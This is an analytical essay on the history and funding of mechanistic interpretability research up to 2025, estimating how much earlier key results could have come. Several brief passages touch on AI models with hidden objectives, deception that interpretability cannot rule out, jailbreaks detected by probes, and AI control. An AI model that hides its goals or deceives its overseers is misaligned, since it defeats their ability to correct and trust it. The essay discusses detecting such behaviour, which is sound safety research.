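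Doubts remained after *Zoom In* was published. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Hubinger's post after the Circuits thread had begun. He thought the strongest argument against the work was that it might not be tractable. The team had inspected neurons and weights by hand, and he did not expect that to scale. He also pointed out that a network's concepts may be easy to understand but very hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover ordinary human concepts from the wiring of a brain. Filan did see promising directions, but thought readers would have to defer to the optimistic researchers because the public evidence was not enough.

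Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until early 2021, left the clearest record of somebody changing their mind. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), written a week after Olah's section appeared, he said he was "significantly more interested and optimistic about mechanistic interpretability" than four years before, and gave Olah much of the credit. Christiano was not a funder, but he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, so his earlier doubts may have had some influence there. But Dario Amodei had also advised the foundation, so it could have heard the case for Olah's work as well.

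A preliminary experiment in *Curve Circuits* excited Christiano most. Setting the curve detectors' activations to zero had reduced InceptionV1's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and substituting the handmade detectors recovered half of the loss. He thought that replacing part of a network without making it worse would provide much stronger evidence than people had for anything else they thought they knew about neural networks. But he cautioned that the sample was small enough that the effect could be noise, and that removing a neuron outright might do so much damage that even a crude imitation would recover half of it.

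Christiano also thought the team could predictably have got much cleaner results by spending more time on the experiment. For example, the handmade detectors worked only in grayscale. This is some of the best evidence that staff was short before 2022. The experiment most likely to persuade a well-informed skeptic was left half finished, and nobody made the obvious improvements the team knew about. An extra person for a few months might have brought about the change of opinion sooner, along with the money for more staff.

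Other explanations for the timing are unrelated to interpretability. Open Philanthropy issued no earlier version of this call for the other three directions either, so something must have delayed the whole effort. Two people, Bergal and Beckstead, ran the call, and the foundation may have lacked the staff to run it sooner. The call also focused on advanced AI built from large neural networks, which many people took more seriously after GPT-3 came out in 2020. Doubts about Olah's approach were therefore probably one constraint among several.

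### People, careers and a journal

Olah did not regard grants as the main obstacle in 2019. He wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists because they already knew how to study circuits and recurring patterns in living things. According to Hubinger, Olah thought those willing to switch fields could get funding and would find experiments much easier to run than in their previous work. The problem he described was that machine learning departments hired and promoted people mainly for conference papers that set a new benchmark record, which a careful description of ten neurons would not do.

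Even Anthropic, with $124 million, had trouble finding the people it wanted. Olah told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's most urgent vacancies were for two kinds of engineer and a security specialist. Researchers were keeping the cluster running, so he expected each hour of an infrastructure engineer's work to free more than an hour of research time. He thought a good engineer in either role could make the cluster at least 10 percent more reliable or efficient, which would be worth millions of dollars. People with these skills were rare, and the security candidates tended to be too specialized or already managers.

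For interpretability, Olah wanted somebody who could build interactive displays of a model's internals and also knew some mathematics. He compared this to early chemistry, which seems to have depended on the development of glassware. Few people had both skills, and the company had to compete for them with other technology firms. Olah said all this on a podcast while recruiting, so he had reason to make the vacancies sound important, but he was unlikely to exaggerate how difficult they were to fill.

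Distill was an attempt to solve the career problem by giving this kind of research its own journal. In their 2018 editorial update, the editors were content for Distill to remain a small "bespoke" publication and expected the editorial team to grow over the coming years. In July 2021, they suspended the journal for a year and said the break might become permanent. Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the announcement.

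By 2021, Distill's editors no longer thought that having somewhere to publish was the main bottleneck for unconventional work. They wrote in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that the articles took too much effort and needed people with both scientific and design skills. They also wrote that a journal's name made little difference to how seriously most institutions took such work, because the more liberal ones would accept a good article wherever it appeared and the conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal.

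The editors were volunteers with other jobs. For some early articles, they had provided more than 50 hours of help with diagrams, writing and presentation, and several had burned out. At 50 hours each, one full-time editor could have helped with about 36 articles a year, far more than the journal published. A foundation could have funded this position at little cost, giving Olah and Cammarata more time for research.

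But paid editors would have solved only part of the problem. Much of the editors' advice came too late, after an article's foundations were set, and they disliked encouraging authors they might then reject. Good supervision has to start at the beginning of a project, and in 2020 the people who could supervise work on circuits were mostly the same five people doing it.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He used data on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, some of which are reserved for particular topics, and found that it takes substantial funding to move a scientist even slightly away from their usual subject. The research may still be good value, since scientists who pursue grants reserved for particular topics tend to be more productive.

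The April 2022 awards fit this pattern. Bau and Fong had been studying the insides of vision models for years, so a grant for mechanistic work required only a small change in their research. Earlier grants would probably have gone to similar researchers, few of whom were working on transformers in 2019. But Myers's estimate may be too pessimistic for newcomers. The biologists in his data had laboratories and reputations to protect, whereas a graduate who hasn't yet chosen a subject has much less to lose, and a neuroscientist on a temporary contract might have been glad of the salary.

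### The cost of a ten-person programme

Suppose a funder had decided in January 2019 to pay for ten people to work on circuits outside the large companies. These figures are assumptions, chosen to be roughly realistic for San Francisco at the time:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two experienced researchers | $400,000 each | $0.80 million |
| Two engineers | $300,000 each | $0.60 million |
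| Five trainees | $150,000 each | $0.75 million |
| One manager | $150,000 | $0.15 million |
| Computing | 32 rented data-center graphics cards, running all year at $3 an hour each | $0.84 million |
| Office, travel and recruitment | 20 percent of salaries | $0.46 million |
| Total | | $3.60 million |

If hiring took six months, the programme would have run for two and a half years by the end of 2021 and cost $9 million. If the trainees needed another six months to become useful, and teaching them took half of the experienced researchers' time during that period, the trainees would have contributed ten person-years of research and the experienced pair four and a half. By comparison, the transformer framework took perhaps four person-years.

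The computing budget is generous for this kind of work. One graphics card is enough to run GPT-2 or train a two-layer model, so the programme could have run dozens of experiments at once, though it could not have trained anything like GPT-3. Christiano thought computing power was very unlikely to be the bottleneck for understanding small parts of networks, because if it were, he would have expected extremely rapid progress.

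The salaries are less certain, because Google and OpenAI paid their best researchers much more than $400,000. Doubling every salary would raise the cost to about $16 million.

Philanthropists could have afforded either sum. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its earlier grant to OpenAI was $10 million a year for three years, nearly three times the annual cost of this programme. Even the more expensive version would have cost only about as much as all the awards made in April 2022, but a single $1 million grant from that round would have covered only about a seventh of the programme's two-year cost.

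The two experienced researchers are the least plausible part of the programme. In early 2019, nearly everyone with much practice at reading circuits was on the Clarity team, and hiring two of its members would have set back the work that the programme was meant to build on. Two capable people from elsewhere could have taught themselves, but slowly, because *Zoom In* would not be published for more than a year. Paying OpenAI to take on the five trainees might have been better. Their salaries would have cost less than a million dollars a year, but the arrangement would also have taken a good deal of the team's time.

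The programme would also have needed a reason to study transformers. In November 2021, a month before the framework appeared, Christiano still advised newcomers that it might be better to stay close to the existing work on vision models. He was somewhat more excited about language models himself, but thought applying the approach to transformers would be tricky. One of his strongest suggestions for a first project was to finish the work on curve detectors.

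That was sensible advice, and the case for it was even stronger in 2019. A programme that followed it would probably have understood much more of InceptionV1 by 2021, and might have completed the experiment Christiano wanted. It would have reached induction heads only if its director had set aside two or three of the ten places for small language models, when the people best placed to advise on the programme were all working on vision.

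## What happened when the field grew after 2022

Nobody ran a ten-person programme on circuits in 2019, but many more than ten people joined the field a few years later. Their work is indirect evidence of what earlier recruits might have done.

There is no proper count of interpretability researchers. The figure of potentially hundreds by 2025 comes from an interviewer's introduction, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours only that the field was "tiny" when he entered it. Author lists and job advertisements also suggest that the field grew. *Zoom In* had six authors in 2020, while Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 survey of open problems had authors from at least a dozen companies, universities and non-profits. Four people developed Anthropic's 2021 framework, but by June 2024 the company's interpretability team had 18 members and was hiring at least seven more, according to Anthropic's *The engineering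 challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024).

Many newcomers entered through MATS, a programme that places them with experienced researchers. Nanda began this work only around 2021, but by 2025 he had mentored about 50 people, mostly through MATS, and about seven of them had gone on to frontier AI companies. The Clarity team never had a supervisor with that much time for mentoring.

The field also received new funding. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million over 2021 and 2022, more than it awarded in the whole April 2022 round, although about a third of Redwood's money paid for a shared office. In April 2025, investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

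### Redwood Research and the REMIX sprint

Redwood was the closest match to the imagined ten-person programme. It started its first research project in mid-2021 with six or seven staff, and planned to double its technical staff every six months. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, two of its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, recall that it had about 20 people a year later, including interns. Growth had seemed obviously good to them because they saw plenty of funding and talented people interested in AI safety.

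Some of these people worked on making models more reliable, and others on interpretability. The interpretability group produced the study of the sentences about John and Mary, after Buck Shlegeris encouraged them to look for a bigger circuit than anyone had found. Redwood then tried the same kind of work with many more people at once.

In late 2022, Redwood Research announced REMIX, a paid research sprint in Berkeley. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month, mostly in December and January. Applicants needed Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience. In the first week, they would learn Redwood's software and repeat its results on induction heads, a small model that checks whether brackets balance, and the John and Mary sentences. Small groups would then each try to explain some behavior of a language model, probably GPT-2 small.

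Redwood's reason for not doing this sooner bears directly on whether more staff would have helped in 2019. It said a big obstacle to spreading the work over many people had been the lack of a clear standard of evidence, without which it expected their results to be unreliable. It thought a method called causal scrubbing now provided that standard.

Suppose a group claims that a certain head only detects whether the current word has occurred before. Causal scrubbing replaces the head's output with its output on a different text, chosen at random from those that give the same answer to that one question. If the claim is right, the model should predict just as well. Parts of the model that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive activations from completely unrelated texts. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

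share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is its loss when its predictions come from unrelated texts. If these are 2, 3 and 5, the explanation recovers two thirds of the performance.

Causal scrubbing was a weaker standard than this suggests. Redwood itself said that the method could reject explanations but not confirm them. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a project that used the REMIX materials, found that it also accepts some wrong explanations. For example, if a model has a loss of 1 on one text and 3 on another, and the replacements turn these into 3 and 1, the average doesn't change, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about both texts. The method also can't distinguish between explanations that describe different procedures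 but always give the same answers.

Shlegeris expressed doubts in the announcement, before anyone arrived. He wrote that Redwood had chosen behaviors it expected to be easy to explain, like someone looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. He thought it plausible that such studies would become less useful after perhaps ten more. He believed the research would probably be worthwhile, but he found it "sort of weird" that a large group could make progress together. Redwood went ahead partly to train people and learn how to run big projects.

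The month produced few finished papers, though a good study of how GPT-2 small determines that one year is later than another seems to have grown out of work begun then. Redwood's courses also supplied some early staff for ARC Evals, the AI testing organization that became METR, so part of the benefit went to other kinds of safety research.

REMIX was a small test of adding staff. Its 30 to 50 participants stayed a month and spent a week of it training, which left roughly two to three person-years for research, less than the four behind the 2021 framework. They also split that time among separate projects and had only just learned the methods. A poor result from them is weak evidence about what ten people could do in two and a half years, but it does suggest that a funder in 2019 could not have made up for a late start by hiring many people at once.

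### What the organisers concluded

Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom during a week's holiday in the middle of REMIX and wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense at all. Ryan Greenblatt says they were both already much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

One reason was that causal scrubbing let Redwood score explanations, and those that people had published over the years got unimpressive scores. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had read the literature as claiming a much better understanding than these scores supported, though Greenblatt acknowledges that they may have read it carelessly.

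Greenblatt's own research was another reason. He studied how models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He picked this question because the choice accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, not because it looked easy. He split each prediction into the effects of single words, pairs of words and larger combinations, then read a lot of random web text to see what each part did. He found a long list of small rules of thumb, such as paying slightly more attention to a capitalized word, and other terms that partly cancelled them. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the result except by training another model.

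If "is" and "was" are typical, extra staff before 2022 could have found more circuits like the one for John and Mary, but these would have covered only a small and unrepresentative part of what a model does. Greenblatt points out that a successful experiment can hide this. A researcher who changes a component and sees the expected effect has found one mechanism, but there may be many smaller ones that together matter more.

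The evidence is limited because Greenblatt never published most of it and it concerns very small models. He thinks larger models are mostly no easier to interpret, though they may be in some respects.

Shlegeris thinks Redwood should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting what they saw instead of developing elaborate methods. His other lesson doesn't fit very well with this one: Redwood should "not do interpretability, basically" and should have thought harder about AI safety plans first. Greenblatt calls this second lesson pretty reasonable. Both now work on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned, so they are judging a field they left. They also admit that they are quicker than Nanda to dwell on a result that fell short of the original goal.

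Redwood shrank as its leaders lost confidence. It had four full-time staff by the time its first paper on control came out in 2023. Shlegeris now calls the plan to double every six months foolish, and says one lesson is to decide what the work should be before hiring people to do it. A director in 2019 would have had much less information for that decision.

### Engineers, and when they began to matter

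The growth went better at Anthropic, partly because the team had an idea worth scaling up. In its June 2024 post, written to recruit engineers, Anthropic said engineering was likely to be one of the major bottlenecks to further progress. But it also said that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *Toy Models of Superposition* had needed relatively little engineering.

One of its examples is shuffling the activations used to train a sparse autoencoder, so that the autoencoder doesn't learn patterns that depend on their order. At first, all the data fit on one graphics card. By the time the team was working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had 100 terabytes to shuffle, or 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each.

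The team's first solution divided the shuffled output among many jobs, each of which had to read the entire dataset to find its share. This took hours, and later days. In the replacement, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and distributes it among, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the next hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, which one machine can do if the data fits in its memory. If it doesn't fit, the team repeats the process on that hundredth.

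Displaying the results was also hard. For each of millions of features, the team needed the words that activated it most strongly in a sample of 100 million tokens, some random weaker examples, and the feature's activation on the surrounding text. Each feature's examples are scattered across the dataset, so processing features one at a time means reading far too much data. The team added an earlier step that reads the dataset once and sorts the data for each group of features into its own file.

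Neither problem required a new idea about neural networks. Anthropic took its shuffling method from a trading firm's blog post and extended it. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability* reports the team's view that the mathematics of a sparse autoencoder is fairly simple and the hard part is spreading the autoencoder over many machines.

Engineers therefore could not substitute for ideas. Anthropic says its team did not know at first whether sparse autoencoders would work, and invested in heavier infrastructure only as experiments made it more confident. Before 2022, there was no such method to scale. An engineer hired in 2019 could have made tools like Garcon available sooner and let researchers try more experiments. That would have helped, but it would not have produced a larger dictionary.

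### Attribution graphs

The best product of the larger teams may be the attribution graph, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025. It addresses the main gap in the 2021 framework, which could not handle MLP layers. Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The method needs a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it reads, but a transcoder reads the residual stream before an MLP layer and predicts what the layer will add to it. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can help to predict the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one. Leaving out constants:

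f_ℓ = σ(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ D_k→ℓ f_k

x_ℓ is the residual stream before MLP layer ℓ, f_ℓ is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and ŷ_ℓ is the layer's predicted output. The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the predictions accurate while keeping few features active.

The researchers then run the model on a single prompt and build a copy of it for that prompt only. In the copy, features replace the MLP neurons, while attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalization keep their values from the original run. The transcoder's predictions are never perfect, so the researchers add back what is missing as an "error node", which makes the copy's output exactly match the model's.

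Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so the input to any feature t is a sum over earlier ones:

input(t) = Σ_s a_s · w_s→t

Each a_s is the strength of s, an earlier feature, embedded token or error node, and w_s→t is the total weight of all the paths from s to t. Each product a_s · w_s→t becomes an arrow in the graph. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Texas" feature receives 6 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 1 from an error node. The "Dallas" feature accounts for three quarters of the "Texas" feature's input.

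The full graph is far too large to read, so a program deletes the items and arrows that contribute little to the answer, and the researchers group similar features by hand. In the remaining graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

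This explanation describes only the copy, so the researchers checked it by changing the features in the original model. When they replaced the features for Texas with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Freezing the attention patterns comes from the thought experiment in the 2021 framework and has the same drawback. The graph shows what heads copied but not why they attended where they did. Error nodes can also hide part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

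More people and more computing power clearly helped here. Training a transcoder on a commercial model takes a company's resources, and 18 people could divide up work that would have been too much for four. But the method builds on an insight from 2021 and the success of dictionary learning in 2023, so a team of the same size in 2019 would have lacked both.

### Small teams and AI assistants

Some results after 2021 needed almost nobody. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a paper in which he studied a small model trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third. He did the core of the research on his own, by examining the weights. If the divisor is 113, the model's score for each possible answer c is roughly:

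score(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The numbers a and b are the inputs, k runs over a few frequencies the model learned, and α_k is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum when c is the right remainder. A wrong answer may give a high value at one frequency but rarely at all of them. The model in effect turns numbers into angles on a clock face and adds the angles, a method nobody programmed into it.

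This explanation is as complete as that of the curve circuit, but the network is much smaller. The result supports the view that one person with the right question could achieve a lot, and that the early field had too few such people. It also shows how much depended on the choice of task, since modular addition has a neat solution and predicting "is" or "was" apparently doesn't.

AI systems can now add labour too. In 2025, Nanda described language models as pretty good at junior-level work and quite bad at expert work, and said they greatly lower the barriers to entering a field. He recommended using them to write code and to find related papers. Help with finding papers might have spared researchers some duplicated work in earlier years.

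In July 2025, Anthropic ran a more direct test by giving an AI agent the earlier exercise in which human teams had looked for a model's hidden objective. A single investigation succeeded 13 percent of the time, but when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. Running more investigations in parallel therefore helped on a problem that had a definite answer and could be studied with existing tools. Those conditions did not hold for interpreting transformers in 2019. The models of 2025 are also already out of date as a guide to what agents can do.

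### The dispute over returns

By 2025, people who agreed about most of these results disagreed sharply about whether the investment had been worthwhile.

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei called for much more interpretability research. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, which he thought researchers could still win if more of them joined in. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reliably find most of a model's problems. He also gave commercial reasons. For instance, the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't leave those to a model that nobody can explain. And models that predict patterns in proteins or DNA often don't help biologists understand those patterns.

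Amodei runs a company that sells AI models and has put more into this research than almost anyone, so he has reasons to be optimistic, but he has also seen more of the unpublished work. His argument is about what future effort would achieve, and it doesn't establish that the same effort would have produced results before the methods existed.

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to give insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the assumption behind the research, not a lack of resources. In their view, a large network is a complex system, which people should study from its overall patterns down rather than from its smallest parts up. If they are right, more money before 2022 would mainly have funded more research based on the same mistaken assumption.

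That goes too far as a description of the record. The Dallas experiment gave insight into a commercial model's behavior, though only for one prompt. Nanda's favourite example is the hidden-objective exercise, in which a New York member of a team using sparse autoencoders finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. He also likes a study in which researchers extracted a strategic concept from the chess program AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters. But Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger case about the original aim of explaining whole networks, which nobody has come near achieving.

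Nanda accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been right to find out how far the ambitious version could go, but that it had not worked out very well. He no longer expects interpretability to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because the part left unexplained will always be large enough to contain deception. He doesn't expect any other method to prove it either. He still wouldn't cut investment in the field by much, because many uses don't require a full understanding. For example, probes can flag a harmful request with little compute, even when a jailbreak has got the model to answer it, because the model often still represents the request as harmful.

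His team later adopted this attitude as policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, choosing those that suit the researchers' skills, and measuring progress on test tasks. Much of the proposed work would not count as mechanistic interpretability. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a response to case studies of what had worked.

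Not everyone welcomed the change. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that most of the field no longer aims for the sort of result that could solve misalignment, though he thought the team's plan was more principled than some others. Greenblatt, who has a similar worry, remembers Hubinger's 2019 post about turning whole models into understandable code and wonders whether people have given up on that goal without saying so.

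Greenblatt also questions how much the successes depended on deep understanding. He says that noticing a single active, suspicious feature was enough in the audits of hidden objectives, and that a much simpler tool might have worked as well. Some researchers think the work is worth doing anyway. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggested that it may at least be good practice for something better.

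If Nanda is right, earlier growth would have produced useful tools sooner and exposed the limits of the ambitious aim sooner. Redwood became disillusioned in less than two years. A similar group starting in 2019 might have tempered later researchers' optimism, but it might also have discouraged funders just before the better methods arrived.

### What newcomers inherited

The growth after 2022 is an imperfect guide to what more staff could have done in 2019, because later newcomers had much more to build on. A student who joined in 2023 could read the 2021 framework, install TransformerLens and repeat the John and Mary study in an afternoon or two. REMIX planned to teach all the field's main results in a week. In 2019, a student on the same salary would have had GPT-2, a tool for drawing attention patterns and a few essays about vision models, and would have made slower progress on less certain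 problems.

The published results also attracted people to the field. Nanda says he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable until he came across Olah's work on vision models. Most applicants to Redwood or MATS had presumably seen similar results. A recruiter in 2019 would have had few to show candidates, and higher pay could not have fully made up for that.

On the other hand, early recruits would have found nearly all the research still to be done. Nanda attributes much of his success to joining when the field was small, which quickly made him one of its most experienced people. Someone who learned the methods two years before he did might also have started teaching two years earlier, and that teaching could have mattered more than anything the person discovered. But before 2021, hardly any methods for studying transformers existed to be taught.

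The field still needs new ideas, even with hundreds of people working on it. Sharkey and colleagues concluded in 2025 that its methods still needed both conceptual and practical improvements.

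## How much earlier each result could have come

Four results on transformers have dates clear enough to compare: induction heads, the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 (the one for the sentences about John and Mary), the toy model of superposition, and sparse autoencoders that work on a language model. In the table, each lag starts on the date the last material prerequisite became public.

| Result | Prerequisites | Last one public | Result published | Lag | Input that best explains the lag |
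|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | The transformer design and a graphics card (inferred) | June 2017 (documented) | December 2021 (documented) | 54 months | Ideas (inferred) |
| Indirect object circuit | GPT-2 small (documented) and PyTorch hooks (inferred) | February 2019 (documented) | November 2022 (documented) | 45 months | Ideas until December 2021, then staff (inferred) |
| Toy model of superposition | A laptop and free software for training small networks (documented) | January 2016 at the latest (inferred) | September 2022 (documented) | 80 months | Ideas (inferred) |
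| Sparse autoencoders on a transformer | BERT's weights, sparse coding and a gaming graphics card (inferred) | November 2018 (documented) | September 2023 (documented) | 58 months | Confidence in the method, and staff (partly documented) |

"Documented" means a source gives the date or shows people getting the result with those inputs. The last column omits money and model access because a university department could have afforded the hardware for all four results, and the models were either public or small enough for anyone to train.

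Two of the lags would be much shorter with a different start or end date. A group in 2018 could have trained a two-layer transformer, but it would have had no large public model in which to check for induction heads. The lag for induction heads falls from 54 months to 25 if it is counted from the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019. The last lag falls to 28 months if the dictionary for BERT counts as the result and the autoencoders of 2023 as only an improvement on it.

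The lags also overlap, so adding them up would count some months twice. Wang's group took much of its method for the indirect object circuit from Anthropic's framework, which did not exist for the first 34 months of the circuit's 45-month lag. If the framework had come earlier, the circuit probably would have too.

### Hindsight bias

All four lags are for a researcher who already knows what to look for, which nobody did at the time. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more predictable than the others did, even when it was false. In research, the same bias makes training a two-layer model in 2018 seem obvious once we know that such a model contains a readable algorithm.

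Induction heads also look simpler now than they did in 2021, so their discovery can seem overdue. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its parameters stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

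But an early search might have failed. In the same work, Muşat and colleagues found that the training time before the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length requires about four times as much training. If real models behave at all similarly, a student with a small budget could easily have stopped too soon and concluded that the second layer did nothing interesting.

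Dead ends are another thing that hindsight hides. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, say they spent a significant amount of time trying to train models without superposition, including models in which only one neuron could be active at once. Those neurons were still polysemantic, and the explanation is surprisingly short. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each one determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens:

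loss = ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second loss is lower, so training favors a neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition. Anyone could have done this calculation in 2020 and saved the team a good deal of work, but hardly anyone had a reason to do it until they had tried to build such a model.

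The lags also include the time the work took. Anthropic's framework took about a year, and moving autoencoders from artificial data to a real model took nine months. A group that had started on the first possible day would still have needed some of that time.

### Who came close at the time

A lag is more credible if somebody at the time tried the idea, proposed it or nearly found it.

The best evidence that induction heads could have been found earlier is the unexplained case of copying in the logit lens post of August 2020, 16 months before Anthropic's paper. Some of the mathematics was also in circulation. Besides the derivation by Dong and colleagues, there was a paper by Shazeer and colleagues that Elhage and colleagues cite as describing attention in a way similar to their own. But there seems to be no record of anyone training a two-layer transformer to read its weights. If the logit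 lens author had started then and needed a year, as the Anthropic team did for its whole framework, the result would have come four months earlier. Finding this one circuit might have taken much less than a year, so the result could have come closer to twelve months earlier.

Vig's group came close to finding the indirect object circuit in its mediation study of April 2020, which patched heads in the same model 31 months before Wang's group published the circuit. We can't tell whether Vig's group would have traced the heads backwards if somebody had suggested it.

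The toy model of superposition came 30 months after *Zoom In* proposed the idea in March 2020, the longest lag of these results. It also has the weakest evidence that anyone was close, because nobody seems to have tried a toy model in between and given up.

The evidence that a result could have come earlier is strongest for sparse autoencoders, because Yun and colleagues did something very similar 30 months before. They cited a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues that had already divided word vectors into factors. Hardware was not much of an obstacle to repeating this work on other transformers. In *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a follow-up to the interim report by Sharkey and colleagues, outsiders trained their own six-layer transformer in about nine hours on four gaming graphics cards. It was a poor language model, but good enough to supply activations for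 their autoencoders.

Some of those 30 months would have passed anyway. Bricken and colleagues searched for quite some time for a metric that showed whether an autoencoder was working, and found no satisfactory one. They also worried, on theoretical grounds, that older methods such as the one used on BERT might find features that the model itself can't read, because those methods search hard for the best sparse description of each activation. Someone who tried the idea in 2021 would have met both problems with less help. Subtracting the nine months that the real models took leaves 21 months. Allowing for some failed attempts, a reasonable guess is that 15 months could have been saved.

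### Serial and parallel work

Extra staff would have saved more time on work that people could easily divide. Two people can examine twice as many of InceptionV1's unexplained neurons in a month as one person can. Working out how two attention heads combine is harder to share, because each step depends on having understood the one before.

If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n times as many staff, the speed-up is:

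speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate the benefit of adding processors. Take a project that would last 36 months, and give it four times the staff:

- If s is 0.5, the speed-up is 1.6 and the project takes 22.5 months.
- If s is 0.8, the speed-up is about 1.18 and the project takes about 31 months.

Even with unlimited staff, the work would still take at least 18 months in the first case and about 29 in the second. The two values of s are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the share for interpretability. The share was probably low for the vision work and high for the transformer framework.

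The formula also assumes that everyone knows what the work is. It leaves out the chance that more people find a missing idea sooner, which matters a lot here because ideas seem to explain most of the lags. Suppose each of n groups, working independently, has a probability p of hitting on the idea in any month. The average wait is:

wait = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

If each group has a one-in-30 chance (p) of finding the result in any given month, a single group waits 30 months on average and four groups wait about eight. This is a much larger reduction than Amdahl's law gives for the same increase in staff. But the eight-month estimate is far too optimistic if the four groups read the same papers and take the same advice. For example, four groups that all decided in 2019 to finish the curve detectors would have had almost no chance of finding induction heads.

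### Soares, Brooks and the case for more attempts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, thinks that serial time is the scarce resource in AI alignment. In his hypothetical example, a problem needs 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at once. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can shorten any of them. If very capable AI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, however much of the divisible work gets done in exchange.

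Soares says his view is more complicated than this. He expects the serial part to be work that needs the right concepts, which in mathematics and physics has sometimes required a new generation of researchers. He counts studying existing AI systems as parallel work, and imagines many people with good transparency tools working out how an AI thinks. By his division, finding a better unit to study than the neuron is mostly serial work, though interpreting the neurons themselves is mostly parallel.

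The toy model of superposition preceded the work on autoencoders, mainly by giving people a reason to try the method. The method didn't depend on it, since the dictionary for BERT came earlier. This kind of delay is easier to shorten than a wait for a necessary result, because one person who already believes in the idea can start without waiting for the toy model.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, gave a different reason for doubting that more people help. Brooks's law, from his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Existing staff have to spend time training the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of four has six and a team of ten has 45.

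Brooks was writing about a single project whose parts had to fit together. His law is a good argument against enlarging the four-person group behind the transformer framework, but a much weaker one against paying four separate pairs of researchers to look for different things. The pairs would have needed some training, but they wouldn't have had to agree with one another.

Several ideas were discovered more than once at about the same time, so they did not depend on one exceptional person. This gives some support to the case for separate attempts. Two groups published successful sparse autoencoders within a month of each other in 2023. Bricken and colleagues say that the interim reports behind the other group's work described independent research on the approach, done in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Vig's and Geiger's groups both arrived at activation patching in 2020, and a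 paper on BERT used a method similar to the logit lens a few months before the logit lens appeared.

Simultaneous discovery also means that another group would have added little at that point. Somebody else published sparse autoencoders a month before Anthropic did, so the field would have had them even if Anthropic had never tried them. An extra group would have helped most where nobody else was close, as with induction heads before 2021 and the toy model before 2022. But in those cases a funder would also have had the least idea what to pay for.

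### Whether faster progress would also have helped capabilities

Some people in AI safety doubt that faster interpretability research is beneficial, because understanding models better may help companies build more powerful ones. Their standard example is H3, a language model design that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, nine months after Anthropic's second paper on induction heads.

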